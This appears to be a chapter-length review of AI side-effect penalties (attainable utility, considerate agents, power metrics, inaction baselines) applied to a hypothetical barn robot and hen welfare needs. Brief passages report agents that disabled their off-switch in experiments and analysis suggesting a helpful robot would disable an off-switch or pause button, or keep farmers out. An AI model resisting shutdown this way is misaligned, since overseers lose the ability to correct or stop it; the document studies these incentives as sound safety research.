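The agent must learn separate Q-values for each auxiliary goal, which takes time. In SafeLife, a run with one encoder goal took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 hours for the agent without a penalty. Turner and colleagues trained each goal's network for a million steps, so training networks for ten needs the same way would take ten million steps, twice the length of a standard run. They suggest that an agent could learn about several goals from the same experience, as it did in the grid worlds, but leave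 this to future work.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three main limits of the original method. It requires computing these Q-functions, has no principled way of choosing λ to meet a safety target, and gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. The penalty alone could not assure a farmer that the robot would block a drinker less than once a month. Better goals would not solve any of these problems, since a designer must learn the Q-values and choose λ whatever the goals are.

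Nayebi is more optimistic about computation, at least for language models. He writes that a version of the penalty is workable for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, but that agents working for several hours will need richer data. Agents in the grid worlds and SafeLife chose from a short list of actions. Robots move continuously, and he describes extending the penalty to them as ongoing work.

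*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options. This is the limit that matters most for hens. If the robot knocks over their perch but can still drive anywhere, even a goal with "perch" in its name may show no loss, because the robot could never roost in the first place.

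## Measuring what the animal can do, not what the agent can do

An auxiliary goal about a hen can still measure only what the robot can do. Suppose the designers of the barn robot add the goal "the hen is fed", with a reward of 1 for every step in which a particular hen has enough to eat. The Q-values in the penalty of Turner and colleagues measure how much of this reward the robot could obtain, for instance by carrying feed to her or keeping out of her way, and the hen's own attainable utility doesn't enter the calculation. Now suppose the robot pushes her into a crate beside a feeder and shuts the door. She will eat as reliably as before, so the robot's attainable utility hardly changes and it receives almost no penalty, even though she can no longer perch, dustbathe or get away from anything.

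More goals would not fix this. The robot can open the crate again, so it keeps nearly all its ability to bring about "the hen is on a perch", even if the hen spends the whole night in the crate. If the robot needs at most five steps to open the crate and five to close it, the limit on reversible changes keeps the difference in its attainable utility below 2 per cent of the maximum.

Needs-based goals in ordinary AUP would still discourage permanent damage. If the robot kills the hen, it can no longer keep her fed, so its attainable utility for that goal drops to zero. But the penalty would miss damage that the robot could undo and doesn't. It could also miss damage far from the robot, such as a broken drinker at the other end of the barn, even though the hens who live there would be affected. Turner accepted this limit in the discussion under *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline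 choices in impact measures*, a 2020 forum post by Victoria Krakovna (username Vika). He wrote that some effects are too distant from the agent to count as a loss of its options, and gave the example of a vase on the other side of the planet.

### The considerate agent

The alternative is to calculate what the hens themselves can achieve. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) propose a way to do this for other agents in general. A *considerate agent* has a reward that includes how its actions affect what others can later achieve.

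In their basic set-up, the acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state. The other agents then act in the environment it leaves behind, following behaviour they acquired beforehand. The acting agent doesn't need to know who they are or how many there are. It has a set of *value functions* and a probability distribution over them, P(V). Each value function V gives the total reward an agent can expect from any given state onwards. Each V might belong to a different agent, or the whole set might be guesses about a single agent.

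The acting agent earns its ordinary task reward, multiplied by α₁, at every step. At the last step it earns something extra:

Final reward = α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

Here r₁ is the task reward, s′ is the terminal state, γ is the discount factor and F(s′) measures how good the terminal state is for the others. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 0, the agent ignores everyone else. With α₁ at 0, it ignores its own task. They give three main definitions of F:

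- *Expected value*: F(s′) = Σ P(V) × V(s′), the average value of the terminal state to the others.
- *Worst case*: F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero.
- *No negative change*: F(s′) = Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. The agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

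The definitions can favour different actions. Suppose a robot can finish its shift in the barn either by scraping the floor bare and straightening a crooked drinker line, or by leaving the line and most of the litter alone. Three equally probable value functions represent a hen's access to water, litter and an escape route.

| | Water | Litter | Escape | Expected value | Worst case | No negative change |
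|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8.0 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Bare floor, straight drinkers | 16 | 3 | 6 | 8.3 | 3 | 6.3 |
| Most litter left, drinkers unchanged | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7.7 | 6 | 7.7 |

Under the expected-value reward, the robot would strip the floor, because better water makes up for the lost litter. The other two rewards favour leaving the litter. The no-negative-change reward prevents this offsetting only between separate value functions. If a designer put water and litter into one function called "the hen's welfare", the robot could again offset a loss in one with a gain in the other.

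Alamdari and colleagues also give each agent its own caring coefficient, and in another version they reward the acting agent according to how the worst-off of the other agents fares. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), a later restatement of this work, adds an intermediate rule that gives larger coefficients to agents with lower expected returns.

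Another version replaces value functions with skills. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a skill with a set of states in which it can start, a way of carrying it out and a condition for stopping. The acting agent earns reward for ending in a state where other agents can start their options. This is close to how the fourth freedom and the fourth domain treat behaviour. Dustbathing could be an option that a hen can start wherever there is loose, dry litter and enough room, and the designer would not have to specify her reward for it. But the basic version checks only whether she can start, so it would count dustbathing as available even if another hen always chased her off after ten seconds.

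#### Living alongside the agent

The two-stage set-up is unrealistic for most barns, where hens are present while the robot works. Alamdari and colleagues say it roughly fits a household robot that operates while the residents are out. A barn whose hens spend the day on the range would be similar.

When agents act at the same time, reward functions replace value functions, and the acting agent receives a share of the reward that the others are probably getting at each step. A robot that blocked the drinkers all morning and moved aside at noon would lose reward for the morning under this version, but not under the two-stage version.

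The two-stage version can also give an agent a reason never to finish. If it expects to lose reward at the end for the state it leaves others in, it can avoid the loss by carrying on. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy ends if there is no discounting, the task reward is negative at every step, and some policy is certain to reach an end. A robot that earns positive reward for a clean floor does not meet the condition on task reward.

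### The Craft-World experiments

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rewards in Craft-World, a small grid modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each agent loses 1 point of reward per step. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second cannot finish.

In the first experiment, the agents entered one after the other. The researchers trained the first agent at values of α₂ from 0 to 7, in steps of 0.01. At 0, it took the key with it when it left. Above 0, it put the key back on its way out. At higher values, it left the key near the door that the second agent would use and carried extra wood to the factory, which reduced its own reward by 12. The sum of both agents' rewards peaked at a middle value of α₂. Beyond that, the first agent was giving up a lot of reward to spare the second agent work that the second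 agent could have done for the same loss or less.

In another experiment the two agents worked at the same time, and the second followed a fixed routine.

| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

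Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worth doing once the caring coefficient α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by a further 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worth doing once α₂ exceeds 1. Even a very low caring coefficient should be enough when a small precaution by a robot prevents a large loss to the hens, provided the designer has estimated the size of the loss about right.

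Two smaller demonstrations show that the choice of reward changes how an agent treats others. In one, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each loses 1 point of reward for every step it walks. With the expected-value reward, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest possible walk. With the no-negative-change reward, it puts the doll back where it found it, because moving it would leave one agent worse off. In the other demonstration, an agent can take a shortcut through a neighbour's garden, but the neighbour then loses 20 points. With the neighbour's coefficient at 0, the agent takes the shortcut. At 1, it walks round the garden. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everybody out, so a third agent has to take the longer path too. Similarly, a robot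 with a very high coefficient for hens might not only avoid harming them but also start keeping people out of the barn.

The options version worked similarly. Five agents would later need a key to a mail room, and the acting agent chose where to leave it. At α₂ = 1, it left the key in the nearest spot, which only two of the five could reach. At α₂ = 5, it chose a room open to four of them, and at 25 it walked to a common area open to all.

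In every experiment, the researchers either supplied the other agents' rewards, routines or skills, or trained those agents first and used the value functions they learned. The experiments therefore test what an agent does with correct information about others. A barn robot's designers would not have that information, and no experiment in the paper tests what happens when the information is wrong.

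### Where a needs framework would enter

Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing as ways to obtain a realistic P(V), but they leave the question open. They warn that if the distribution is wrong, designers may believe that a policy sustains wellbeing when it does not. Designers could observe or simulate hens, but crowdsourcing would collect people's opinions about hens.

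A needs framework could fill this gap. Each need on the list would become a value function for the hen. One function would give the access to water she can expect from a given state, another would give her chances of dustbathing, and so on. The framework would supply the set of functions and perhaps some indication of their relative weight. In the simplest form of the proposal, the needs would instead become goals for the robot. The list of goals could be the same in both cases, but the functions here would measure how well the hen can achieve them.

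P(V) also changes its meaning. For a person whose goal is unknown, P(V) is the probability that goal V is the real one. A hen has all her needs at once, so for her P(V) is the weight given to each need. The expected-value reward is still calculated the same way, but the worst-case reward changes from a precaution against guessing the goal wrongly to a rule that protects whichever need is least well met.

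The original work hardly mentions animals. Alamdari and colleagues want an agent to consider even passive processes such as waterways, but the only animal they discuss is a deer, in an appendix. The deer eats the plants in a vegetable garden, and the acting agent might give this option a negative weight and build a fence to keep the deer out. The 2024 paper refers to "other (human) agents".

### A hen does not act optimally

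Attainable utility is the *most* reward obtainable from a situation. This is the wrong measure for an animal if it assumes that the animal makes perfect decisions. Suppose the robot moves a drinker to the other side of a partition. A hen who knew the layout and planned her route perfectly would lose a few seconds. A real hen might keep going back to the old place, fail to see the drinker from where she stands, or refuse to walk past the robot.

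The calculation therefore has to use the hen's own actions, perception and habits. Alamdari and colleagues describe an earlier shortcut, empathic Q-learning, which estimates another agent's value by the reward the first agent would get if the two swapped places. This assumes that both get reward from at least some of the same things, but a cleaning robot gets none from a dust bath. The considerate-agent formulas avoid this problem because a V can describe the expected results of imperfect behaviour, but somebody still has to model that behaviour.

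Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer such a model for humans. They design a robot whose only reward is the power of the people around it, and by power they mean, roughly, how many different goals a person could achieve. The robot neither knows nor guesses anyone's actual goal. The calculation for each person has four steps:

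1. A goal is an event, such as being in a certain place at a certain time. The reward is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so the value of a situation for that goal is the probability of success.
2. The robot predicts what the person would do if they had that goal. The prediction mixes a habit, with weight ν (nu), and deliberate choice, with weight 1 − ν. Deliberate choice is imperfect. Better actions are more likely, and a *rationality parameter*, β (beta), sets how much more likely. The person also has fixed beliefs, which may be false, about what others will do.
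3. The robot estimates the probability, V(g), that this behaviour would actually achieve goal *g*.
4. It combines the probabilities into one number, W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, where ζ (zeta) is above 1. The unit is the bit, and a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit.

With ζ at 2, as in their experiment, reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. A person with four goals and only a 50 per cent chance of achieving each scores log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero bits.

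The second and third steps are the useful ones for the moved drinker. In this example, which again uses invented figures, the hen has a 90 per cent chance of drinking within ten minutes if she walks to the right place and a 10 per cent chance if she walks to the wrong one. With ν at 0.5, she goes by habit to the drinker's original place half the time. With β at 5, she picks the right place 98 per cent of the time when she does choose. Her overall chance of drinking is 89 per cent before the move, when habit and choice mostly agree, and 49 per cent after it. A perfect planner would have a 90 per cent chance both times, so a penalty based on optimal behaviour would be zero.

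Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small grid world with one robot and one person behind a locked door. Every open square counted as a possible goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about which square the person wanted. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one simulated person. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real human subjects and for independent attempts to break the method.

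#### What would have to change for animals

The first change is to replace a broad set of goals with a short list of needs. Heitzig and Potham count almost any event a person might want as a goal, partly because it is hard to compile a list of fundamental capabilities. For hens, this would make "standing in the north-west corner at 3.15" count as much as reaching water. A needs framework supplies a shorter list, but their formula requires every possible course of events to achieve at least one goal, which a short list doesn't guarantee. If a hen had no chance of meeting any need, the sum would be zero, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and the robot's reward would become infinitely negative. They mention that adding a small constant would fix a related problem with zero values, and the same fix should work here.

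Needs also recur, but each goal in the power metric is an event that happens once. A hen, for example, has to drink every day. A designer could define a separate event for each period, such as "has drunk by dusk today", and add up the results.

Heitzig and Potham's behavioural model takes people's habits largely from social norms, which language models can pick up from text. For hens, the designer would have to estimate both habits and β, which can vary from state to state, by watching hens. If frightened hens choose badly, a low β around fast-moving machines would lower the estimate of what they can achieve, giving the robot a reason to move slowly. What a hen can see, hear and remember also limits which actions she can choose between, and the designer would have to model those limits for each species.

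Heitzig and Potham model people as expecting the robot to take the worst action that it has not publicly ruled out. They don't claim that this is realistic, but it suits humans because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments, for instance by labelling its buttons. The assumption fails for hens, which can't read a label or understand a promise. Because a robot heavy enough to crush a hen would always be able to do so, the model would treat her as expecting to be crushed wherever she goes. It would have to use her actual expectations instead, learned from how the robot has moved before.

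Their formula for adding up individuals may also fail to protect an individual in a large group. They choose it so that taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to one other person who already has such a choice. But large gains to two others can outweigh the loss, and in a barn of thousands of hens, gains to the others could outweigh one hen's loss of her last choice.

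### Gains and losses

AUP penalises gains as well as losses mainly to discourage the agent from escaping shutdown. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) saw the need for this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, when they compared the agent with one that had never acted. Agents with a *decrease-only penalty*, which counts only losses, disabled their off-switch, while agents penalised for any change did not.

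This reason does not apply to a hen's attainable utility. Suppose a hen is stuck behind a pallet and the robot moves it, raising her attainable utility for water from 10 to 60. A penalty on absolute change would penalise the robot by 50, the same as for trapping her, so the robot would drive around the pallet instead of moving it. Krakovna and colleagues note more generally that penalising every difference can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only decreases does.

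They also show that many side-effect penalties are weighted sums of differences in value between a baseline and the current state, and that a designer can decide how to treat gains separately from what counts as a source of value. In their penalties every value is the acting agent's own, but a designer could put the hen's values into the same sum. With a decrease-only rule, it would be:

Animal penalty = Σₙ wₙ × max(Vₙ(baseline) − Vₙ(now), 0)

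Vₙ is what the hen can achieve for need *n*, given how hens behave, and wₙ is the weight of that need. Nobody has tested this combination. It would not make the robot accept shutdown, so a designer would still need a separate penalty on changes in the robot's own abilities, or another safeguard.

For a robot whose job is to clean floors, ignoring gains seems safer than rewarding them. Rewarding gains, as the expected-value reward and the power metric do, would encourage the robot to free trapped hens, whereas the decrease-only penalty merely permits it. But Heitzig and Potham found by analysis that a robot that increases human power will usually disable an off-switch that would destroy it, since a destroyed robot can no longer help, and may disable even a pause button if it considers itself very helpful. A robot rewarded for helping hens could have the same incentive.

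### Bad barns and foxes

A decrease-only penalty still needs a baseline to measure the decrease from. For animals, the choice of baseline largely determines whether the robot must only avoid doing harm or must also prevent harm from other causes.

With a starting-state baseline, the agent may try to stop changes that it did not cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. They tested for this in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish moves towards a hungry person who eats it when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent has to walk to a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, penalties based on relative reachability and on attainable utility both led the agent to knock the dish off, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish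 alone.

If the dish were a hen and the diner a fox, a starting-state baseline would give the robot a reason to block the fox, because the hen was alive when the robot's shift began. An inaction baseline would not penalize the robot for letting the fox take the hen, because she would also die if the robot did nothing. Most farmers would prefer that the robot interfere in this case. The fox also needs food, but the penalty would count that need only if the designer had included foxes.

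#### The future-task method

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give a formal condition for interference. They set the task reward to zero, so the agent earns only the auxiliary reward. If the agent could then earn more by departing from a default policy, such as standing still, the auxiliary reward gives it an incentive to interfere.

The method rewards the agent for remaining able to reach possible future goals, and its simplest version easily gives the agent an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In a two-state example, the world moves irreversibly from the first state to the second unless the agent intervenes. The agent has an incentive to intervene whenever the probability of a future goal in the first state is more than 1 − γ times the probability of one in the second. If γ is 0.99, the first probability only has to be more than a hundredth of the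 second. If the first state is "hen alive" and the second is "hen eaten", almost any goal distribution taken from a needs framework would meet this condition, because these frameworks don't include being eaten among an animal's needs.

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has followed the default policy since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a future goal only once both have reached it, so it gains nothing by preserving goals that would have been lost anyway. They prove that this prevents interference when events are not random. In the sushi world, adding the second agent reduced interference from every episode to none. When neural networks estimated the values instead of computing them exactly, average interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. In a puzzle where the agent could get two boxes permanently stuck, exact versions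 of the method cut side effects from 2 to 0. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and the approximate version cut side effects from 3 to about 1.

Random events make the comparison harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person would break the vase, but it should also not break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent of cases. It would have to know what would have happened on this occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to find that out except in a simulation. Likewise, if a fox visits the barn one night in ten, a robot can't compare its own conduct with what the fox would have done that night.

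The no-negative-change reward for considerate agents uses the starting state as its baseline. Without discounting or randomness, it equals a future-task reward with the same baseline, except that it measures the animal's abilities instead of the agent's. So it would lead the robot to protect the hen from the fox, and to resist anything else that would leave her worse off than at the start of the shift, including the farmer who comes to take her to slaughter. Alamdari and colleagues leave other baselines to future work.

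#### A hen whose conditions are already poor

The starting-state baseline seems better for hens in the fox example, but worse for a hen that is already badly kept. If there was no litter when the robot arrived, then having no litter is the standard, and the robot gets no penalty for keeping it that way. Worse, it also gets no penalty for blocking the door when the keeper brings fresh litter, because the hen is no worse off than at the start. An inaction baseline would count the loss, since the keeper would have got in if the robot had done nothing.

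The table shows how a decrease-only penalty on the hen's attainable utility applies to five situations. The last column uses a fixed standard, such as the Five Freedoms, instead of a baseline.

| Situation | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction | Fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barn never had litter, and the robot leaves it so | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
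| A drinker fails by itself, and the robot ignores it | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| The robot blocks a keeper who is bringing litter | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| A fox takes a hen, and the robot does not intervene | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| The robot opens a door for its work and leaves it open, and a fox gets in | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty for opening, but none for failing to close | Penalty |

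The last row adapts an example by Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind breaks a vase inside if the door stays open. With stepwise inaction and a look-ahead, the agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to go back and close the door. They therefore recommend measuring from the start of the episode.

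The stepwise baseline was a remedy for *offsetting*, in which the robot rescues the vase from the belt for the reward and then puts it back. Doing this to a hen would be terrible, but a penalty only on decreases in her attainable utility should remove most of the incentive. The robot in the vase example kept being penalized after the rescue because the rescue was a change. A robot that lifts a hen off a moving manure belt has reduced nothing she can achieve, so it has no penalty to escape by putting her back. The experiments of 2018 partly support this. With the inaction baseline, every penalty on absolute change led to offsetting, while the decrease-only version of relative reachability avoided it if the agent did not discount the time needed to reach a state. With discounting, that version also led to offsetting. Measuring from the start therefore looks better for animals than the stepwise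 baseline that AUP uses, although the vase experiments measured the agent's abilities and not the vase's.

"Doing nothing" also needs a sensible definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where a driver who does nothing crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. If a barn robot keeps rolling when it stops choosing actions, the default may be a collision with a hen, which would then count as normal. Braking to a halt would be a better default.

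#### Default or standard

Inaction baselines have a deeper problem where animals depend on the machine. Suppose the robot has replaced the worker who used to check the drinkers. If it did nothing, the drinkers would go unchecked and the hens would go thirsty, so a robot that keeps half the drinkers working has caused no decrease relative to that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but they hold that the agent has not caused them, so they are not its side effects. That is reasonable for a passer-by, but someone who has taken over the care of an animal has a duty to feed it, and few people would excuse a keeper because the animal would have starved anyway.

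A commenter on the forum post asked whether the baseline should reflect what ought to happen. Vika replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, and that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. For farmed animals, the Five Freedoms are at least a published answer. A penalty could measure how far a hen's welfare falls short of them, regardless of the barn's condition when the robot arrived.

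Such a penalty would hardly be about side effects any more. The freedoms are ideals that no hen fully attains, so the shortfall would never reach zero. The part that the robot cannot influence would be subtracted from the reward whatever it did, so it would not affect the robot's choices. But the robot would have a reason to reduce every part that it can influence. It might abandon its work on the floor to fetch litter, or keep out the crew who come to collect the birds, and a farmer would probably switch it off.

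A narrower use of the standard seems more workable. The default policy would be inaction for everything outside the robot's responsibilities, such as foxes and the farmer's decisions. For any duty the robot has taken over, the default would be what a competent keeper would have done. The freedoms already describe much of this, including fresh water within easy reach, a comfortable place to rest and prompt attention to injuries. The robot would be penalized for neglecting a drinker but not for a barn built without perches. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer supplies the default policy, so their method allows this one. Someone would still have to write the policy for each barn and decide which duties the robot has taken over.

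## Turning a listed need into a reward function

For each need, the animal penalty compares how well a hen can meet it now with how well she could have met it under the baseline. Calculating either value requires a reward function for that need, which the frameworks don't provide. For example, the designer can't tell from "freedom from hunger and thirst" what reward to assign when a hen last drank an hour ago. The designer also can't use one formula for every need, because body water is a quantity, nesting is a behavior, and fear is a feeling.

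### Water, warmth and health

Animals keep their body water, temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called *homeostasis*. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) bases a theory of reward on this process. Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain how animals learn, but a designer can use their formulas.

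The theory describes the animal's body by a set of internal variables, h₁ to h_N. Each variable has a *set point*, h*, which is its ideal value. The *drive* is the distance between the body's present state, H, and the set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for a drink, a meal or anything else that changes the body is the fall in drive that results:

r = D(H before) − D(H after)

The numbers n and m control how the drive grows. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a restatement of the theory. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n > m > 1, which makes the drive from a single need grow faster than the shortfall.

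Suppose water is the only variable, n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the hen's water deficit. The table uses invented figures to show what a 10 ml drink is worth to her.

| Deficit before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ml | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 ml | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| None | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same drink gives the thirstiest hen five times as much reward as the slightly thirsty one, and drinking more makes a hen who has had enough worse off. These results seem right for water, but the reward for drinking shrinks when a hen is also hungry. If the thirstiest hen is short of food by 30 units on a comparable scale, drinking lowers her drive from 1,273 to 985, so the reward is only 288. Keramati and Gutkin count this as a success, because one strong need does suppress others in real animals. Calcium deprivation, for example, reduces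 the appetite for phosphorus. In a side-effect penalty it would be a fault, since the robot would lose less reward for blocking a hen's drinker if she was also hungry. A designer can avoid this by giving each need its own drive.

#### Why a thirsty hen seems to have better prospects

The reward formula has a more serious problem when a penalty uses it. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted deviations from the set points as small as possible. Their proof compares different ways of behaving from the same starting state, whereas a penalty compares different states. A little algebra shows why this matters:

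Total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of all later drives)

D₀ is the drive at the start. It is fixed for a given start, so the hen can collect more reward only by keeping her later drives low. The theory requires discounting because, without it, the total reward depends only on the first and last states, however thirsty the hen becomes in between. A hen that starts thirstier has a larger D₀, so she has more reward to collect.

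In the simplest case, the drive equals the deficit in millilitres, γ is 0.99 and a hen at a drinker takes in 10 ml per step. A hen who has drunk enough can get no reward, while one who is 30 ml short can get discounted rewards of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, for a total of 29.7. If the robot kept the hens from water all morning and let them back at noon, their attainable utility for water would have gone up, so a decrease-only penalty would be zero.

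The remedy is to set the reward at every step to −D, the negative of the drive. The hen that has drunk enough then has an attainable utility of 0 and the thirsty hen has −59.6, so the penalty counts the morning without water as a loss. The discount factor must also be close enough to one that the calculation covers the hours when a dry drinker does most of its harm.

#### Temperature, illness and pleasure

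Even for body temperature, the set point can move. In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, the immune response to an infection raises the body's temperature, which increases its deviation from the set point for a while but helps to end the illness sooner. With a fixed set point and a short horizon, cooling a feverish hen would count as an improvement. Animals also prepare for disturbances they can predict. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that learns to start shivering when a bell signals that cold is coming. Hens might likewise learn to drink before the robot's daily pass along the drinker line, in which case an interruption at a regular hour would harm them less than one at random times.

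Health as a whole has no obvious set point, but it can be defined as a probability. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines the health of an artificial agent that must keep itself going as the probability that it will avoid *terminal states*, from which it cannot recover, over some period. A designer could similarly define a hen's health as her probability of surviving the next month. That would cover disease fairly well but largely miss a crushed foot, because a lame hen may live as long as the farmer keeps the flock. The designer could count permanent lameness as a terminal state too. The paper also treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, in proportion to the time and energy needed to undo a change, and this seems a better measure of injuries that heal slowly or badly.

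None of these formulas accounts for enjoyment. A hen's best possible state is a drive of zero, but the nutrition domain also includes variety in food. *Pleasures, pains and animal welfare* (1998) argues that natural selection produced unpleasant and pleasant feelings as separate processes, not as two ends of one scale. If so, the pleasures on the list need their own reward functions, and nobody has an equally simple formula for them.

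### Nesting and dustbathing

*Recognizing behavioral needs* (Friend, 1989) defined behavioural needs as behaviours that arise largely from internal stimuli and whose prolonged prevention may compromise the animal's welfare. *The notion of ethological 'need', models of motivation and animal welfare* (Hughes and Duncan, 1988) drew attention to another feature, that performing a behaviour can affect an animal's motivation apart from anything the behaviour produces. According to an overview in Canadian Poultry Magazine, researchers generally consider deprivation more likely to harm welfare when a behaviour has both features.

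Critics of the concept point out that hardly any behaviour has purely internal causes. A hen's motivation to dustbathe, for example, rises as oil and parasites build up in her feathers, but it also rises when she sees suitable litter. Jensen and Toates argued in 1993 that whole behaviours should not be sorted into needs and non-needs, because internal and external causes always work together.

A designer doesn't have to settle this argument, but the two features affect different parts of the reward function. If the urge is partly internal, hens will still want litter after it is removed, so the loss should count even in a barn where they can no longer see any. *Hens are motivated to dustbathe in peat* reports tests on 28 hens, which were motivated whether or not they had grown up with a suitable material. Sows are an even clearer case. *Welfare of pigs on farm*, an opinion from the European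 Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes sows about to give birth rooting and pawing at a bare floor when they have no nesting material, even in crates.

#### The behaviour or its product

If performing a behaviour matters in itself, the reward function has to count the behaviour rather than its result. The best evidence comes from Hughes, Duncan and Brown (1989), who found in *The performance of nest building by domestic hens* that hens kept building even when they already had a finished nest. They concluded that keepers cannot safeguard an animal's welfare just by providing the surroundings its own behaviour would have created.

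Duncan and Kite (1989) qualify this in *Nest site selection and nest-building behaviour in domestic fowl*. A hen does not have to make the nest herself, as long as she can perform nest-building behaviour in a ready-moulded one. She mainly needs material that she can shape with her body and feet. Even so, most hens chose a traditional litter nest over a ready-moulded one.

So "a nest exists" is the wrong goal for the penalty. A robot could rake all the loose material out of the nest boxes and lose no reward, as long as it left the moulded hollows. A goal based on the product of dustbathing would fail in a similar way. Dustbathing removes stale oil and keeps the plumage insulating, so the goal might be "feathers in good condition", but a machine could achieve this by blowing the hens clean, without any litter. The reward functions for nutrition and health wouldn't make up for these failures,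 since there is no evidence that hens without litter or nest boxes lay fewer eggs or have worse health.

The reward function must require the complete dustbathing behaviour in a suitable material, because the movements alone are not enough. Caged hens perform *sham dustbathing*, going through the whole sequence on bare wire. *Why do hens sham dustbathe when they have litter?* describes an experiment that allowed litter-deprived hens to dustbathe, sham dustbathe or only look at dust, and then gave them litter. Hens that had sham dustbathed did not dustbathe any less afterwards. A camera that recognised dustbathing by its movements would wrongly count these hens as satisfied.

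Drinking may matter to an animal for more than the hydration it provides. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that received the water by mouth pecked eagerly until they had had enough. Others received the same amount through a tube into the stomach and never took up pecking, although the water hydrated them just as well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge the value of water by sensing it in the mouth. A reward function based on hydration would score drinking and tube delivery equally. For most purposes this is harmless, but it is a reason to write the goal as "the hen drinks" and to use hydration only to set how much each drink counts.

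#### Writing a behaviour as a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to a single moment, but a dust bath takes 20 to 30 minutes, so the state has to include some memory of what the hen has done. This could be a simple counter for each hen, u, that goes up by 1 every day and returns to 0 when she completes a bath in dry litter. Given the chance, hens bathe about every other day, so the penalty on any day could be max(u − 2, 0). For a hen who has just bathed, a day without litter adds no penalty, while a week without it adds 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5, or 15. The robot could then clear a wet patch in the evening if workers always put down fresh litter the next morning, but it would lose a lot of reward for permanently removing the litter.

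This counter is a drive with a set point, except that only performing the behaviour brings it down. It also accounts for interrupted dustbathing, which is missed if a hen only has to be able to start. A hen chased off by others after ten seconds does not reset her counter. However, the counter assumes that a hen's urge to dustbathe builds up steadily while litter is missing, and Olsson and Keeling's *Why in Earth?* describes the motivational evidence on dustbathing as somewhat conflicting.

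LayWel, a European research project on laying hens, concluded that hens value an enclosed nest highly in the 40 minutes or so before they lay, and seem to have an instinctive need for about 20 minutes of pre-laying behaviour. The reward could be 1 if a hen completes this behaviour undisturbed before she lays, and 0 otherwise. Her attainable utility is then the probability that she does so. By this measure, a robot working around the nest boxes does no harm when no hen is about to lay, but the same work might do harm half an hour later. EFSA's *Welfare of broilers on farm* adds that hens seem to have one motivation for finding a nest site and another for building there, so a careful designer would write a separate reward function for each.

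### Fear and the fifth domain

A designer can describe the situations likely to cause fear, even though fear has no set point and no behaviour that completes it. The designer could start with a reward of −1 for every step in which a hen has a moving machine close by and no way past it. This reward fits in the fourth domain, and the hen's attainable utility falls whenever the robot corners her.

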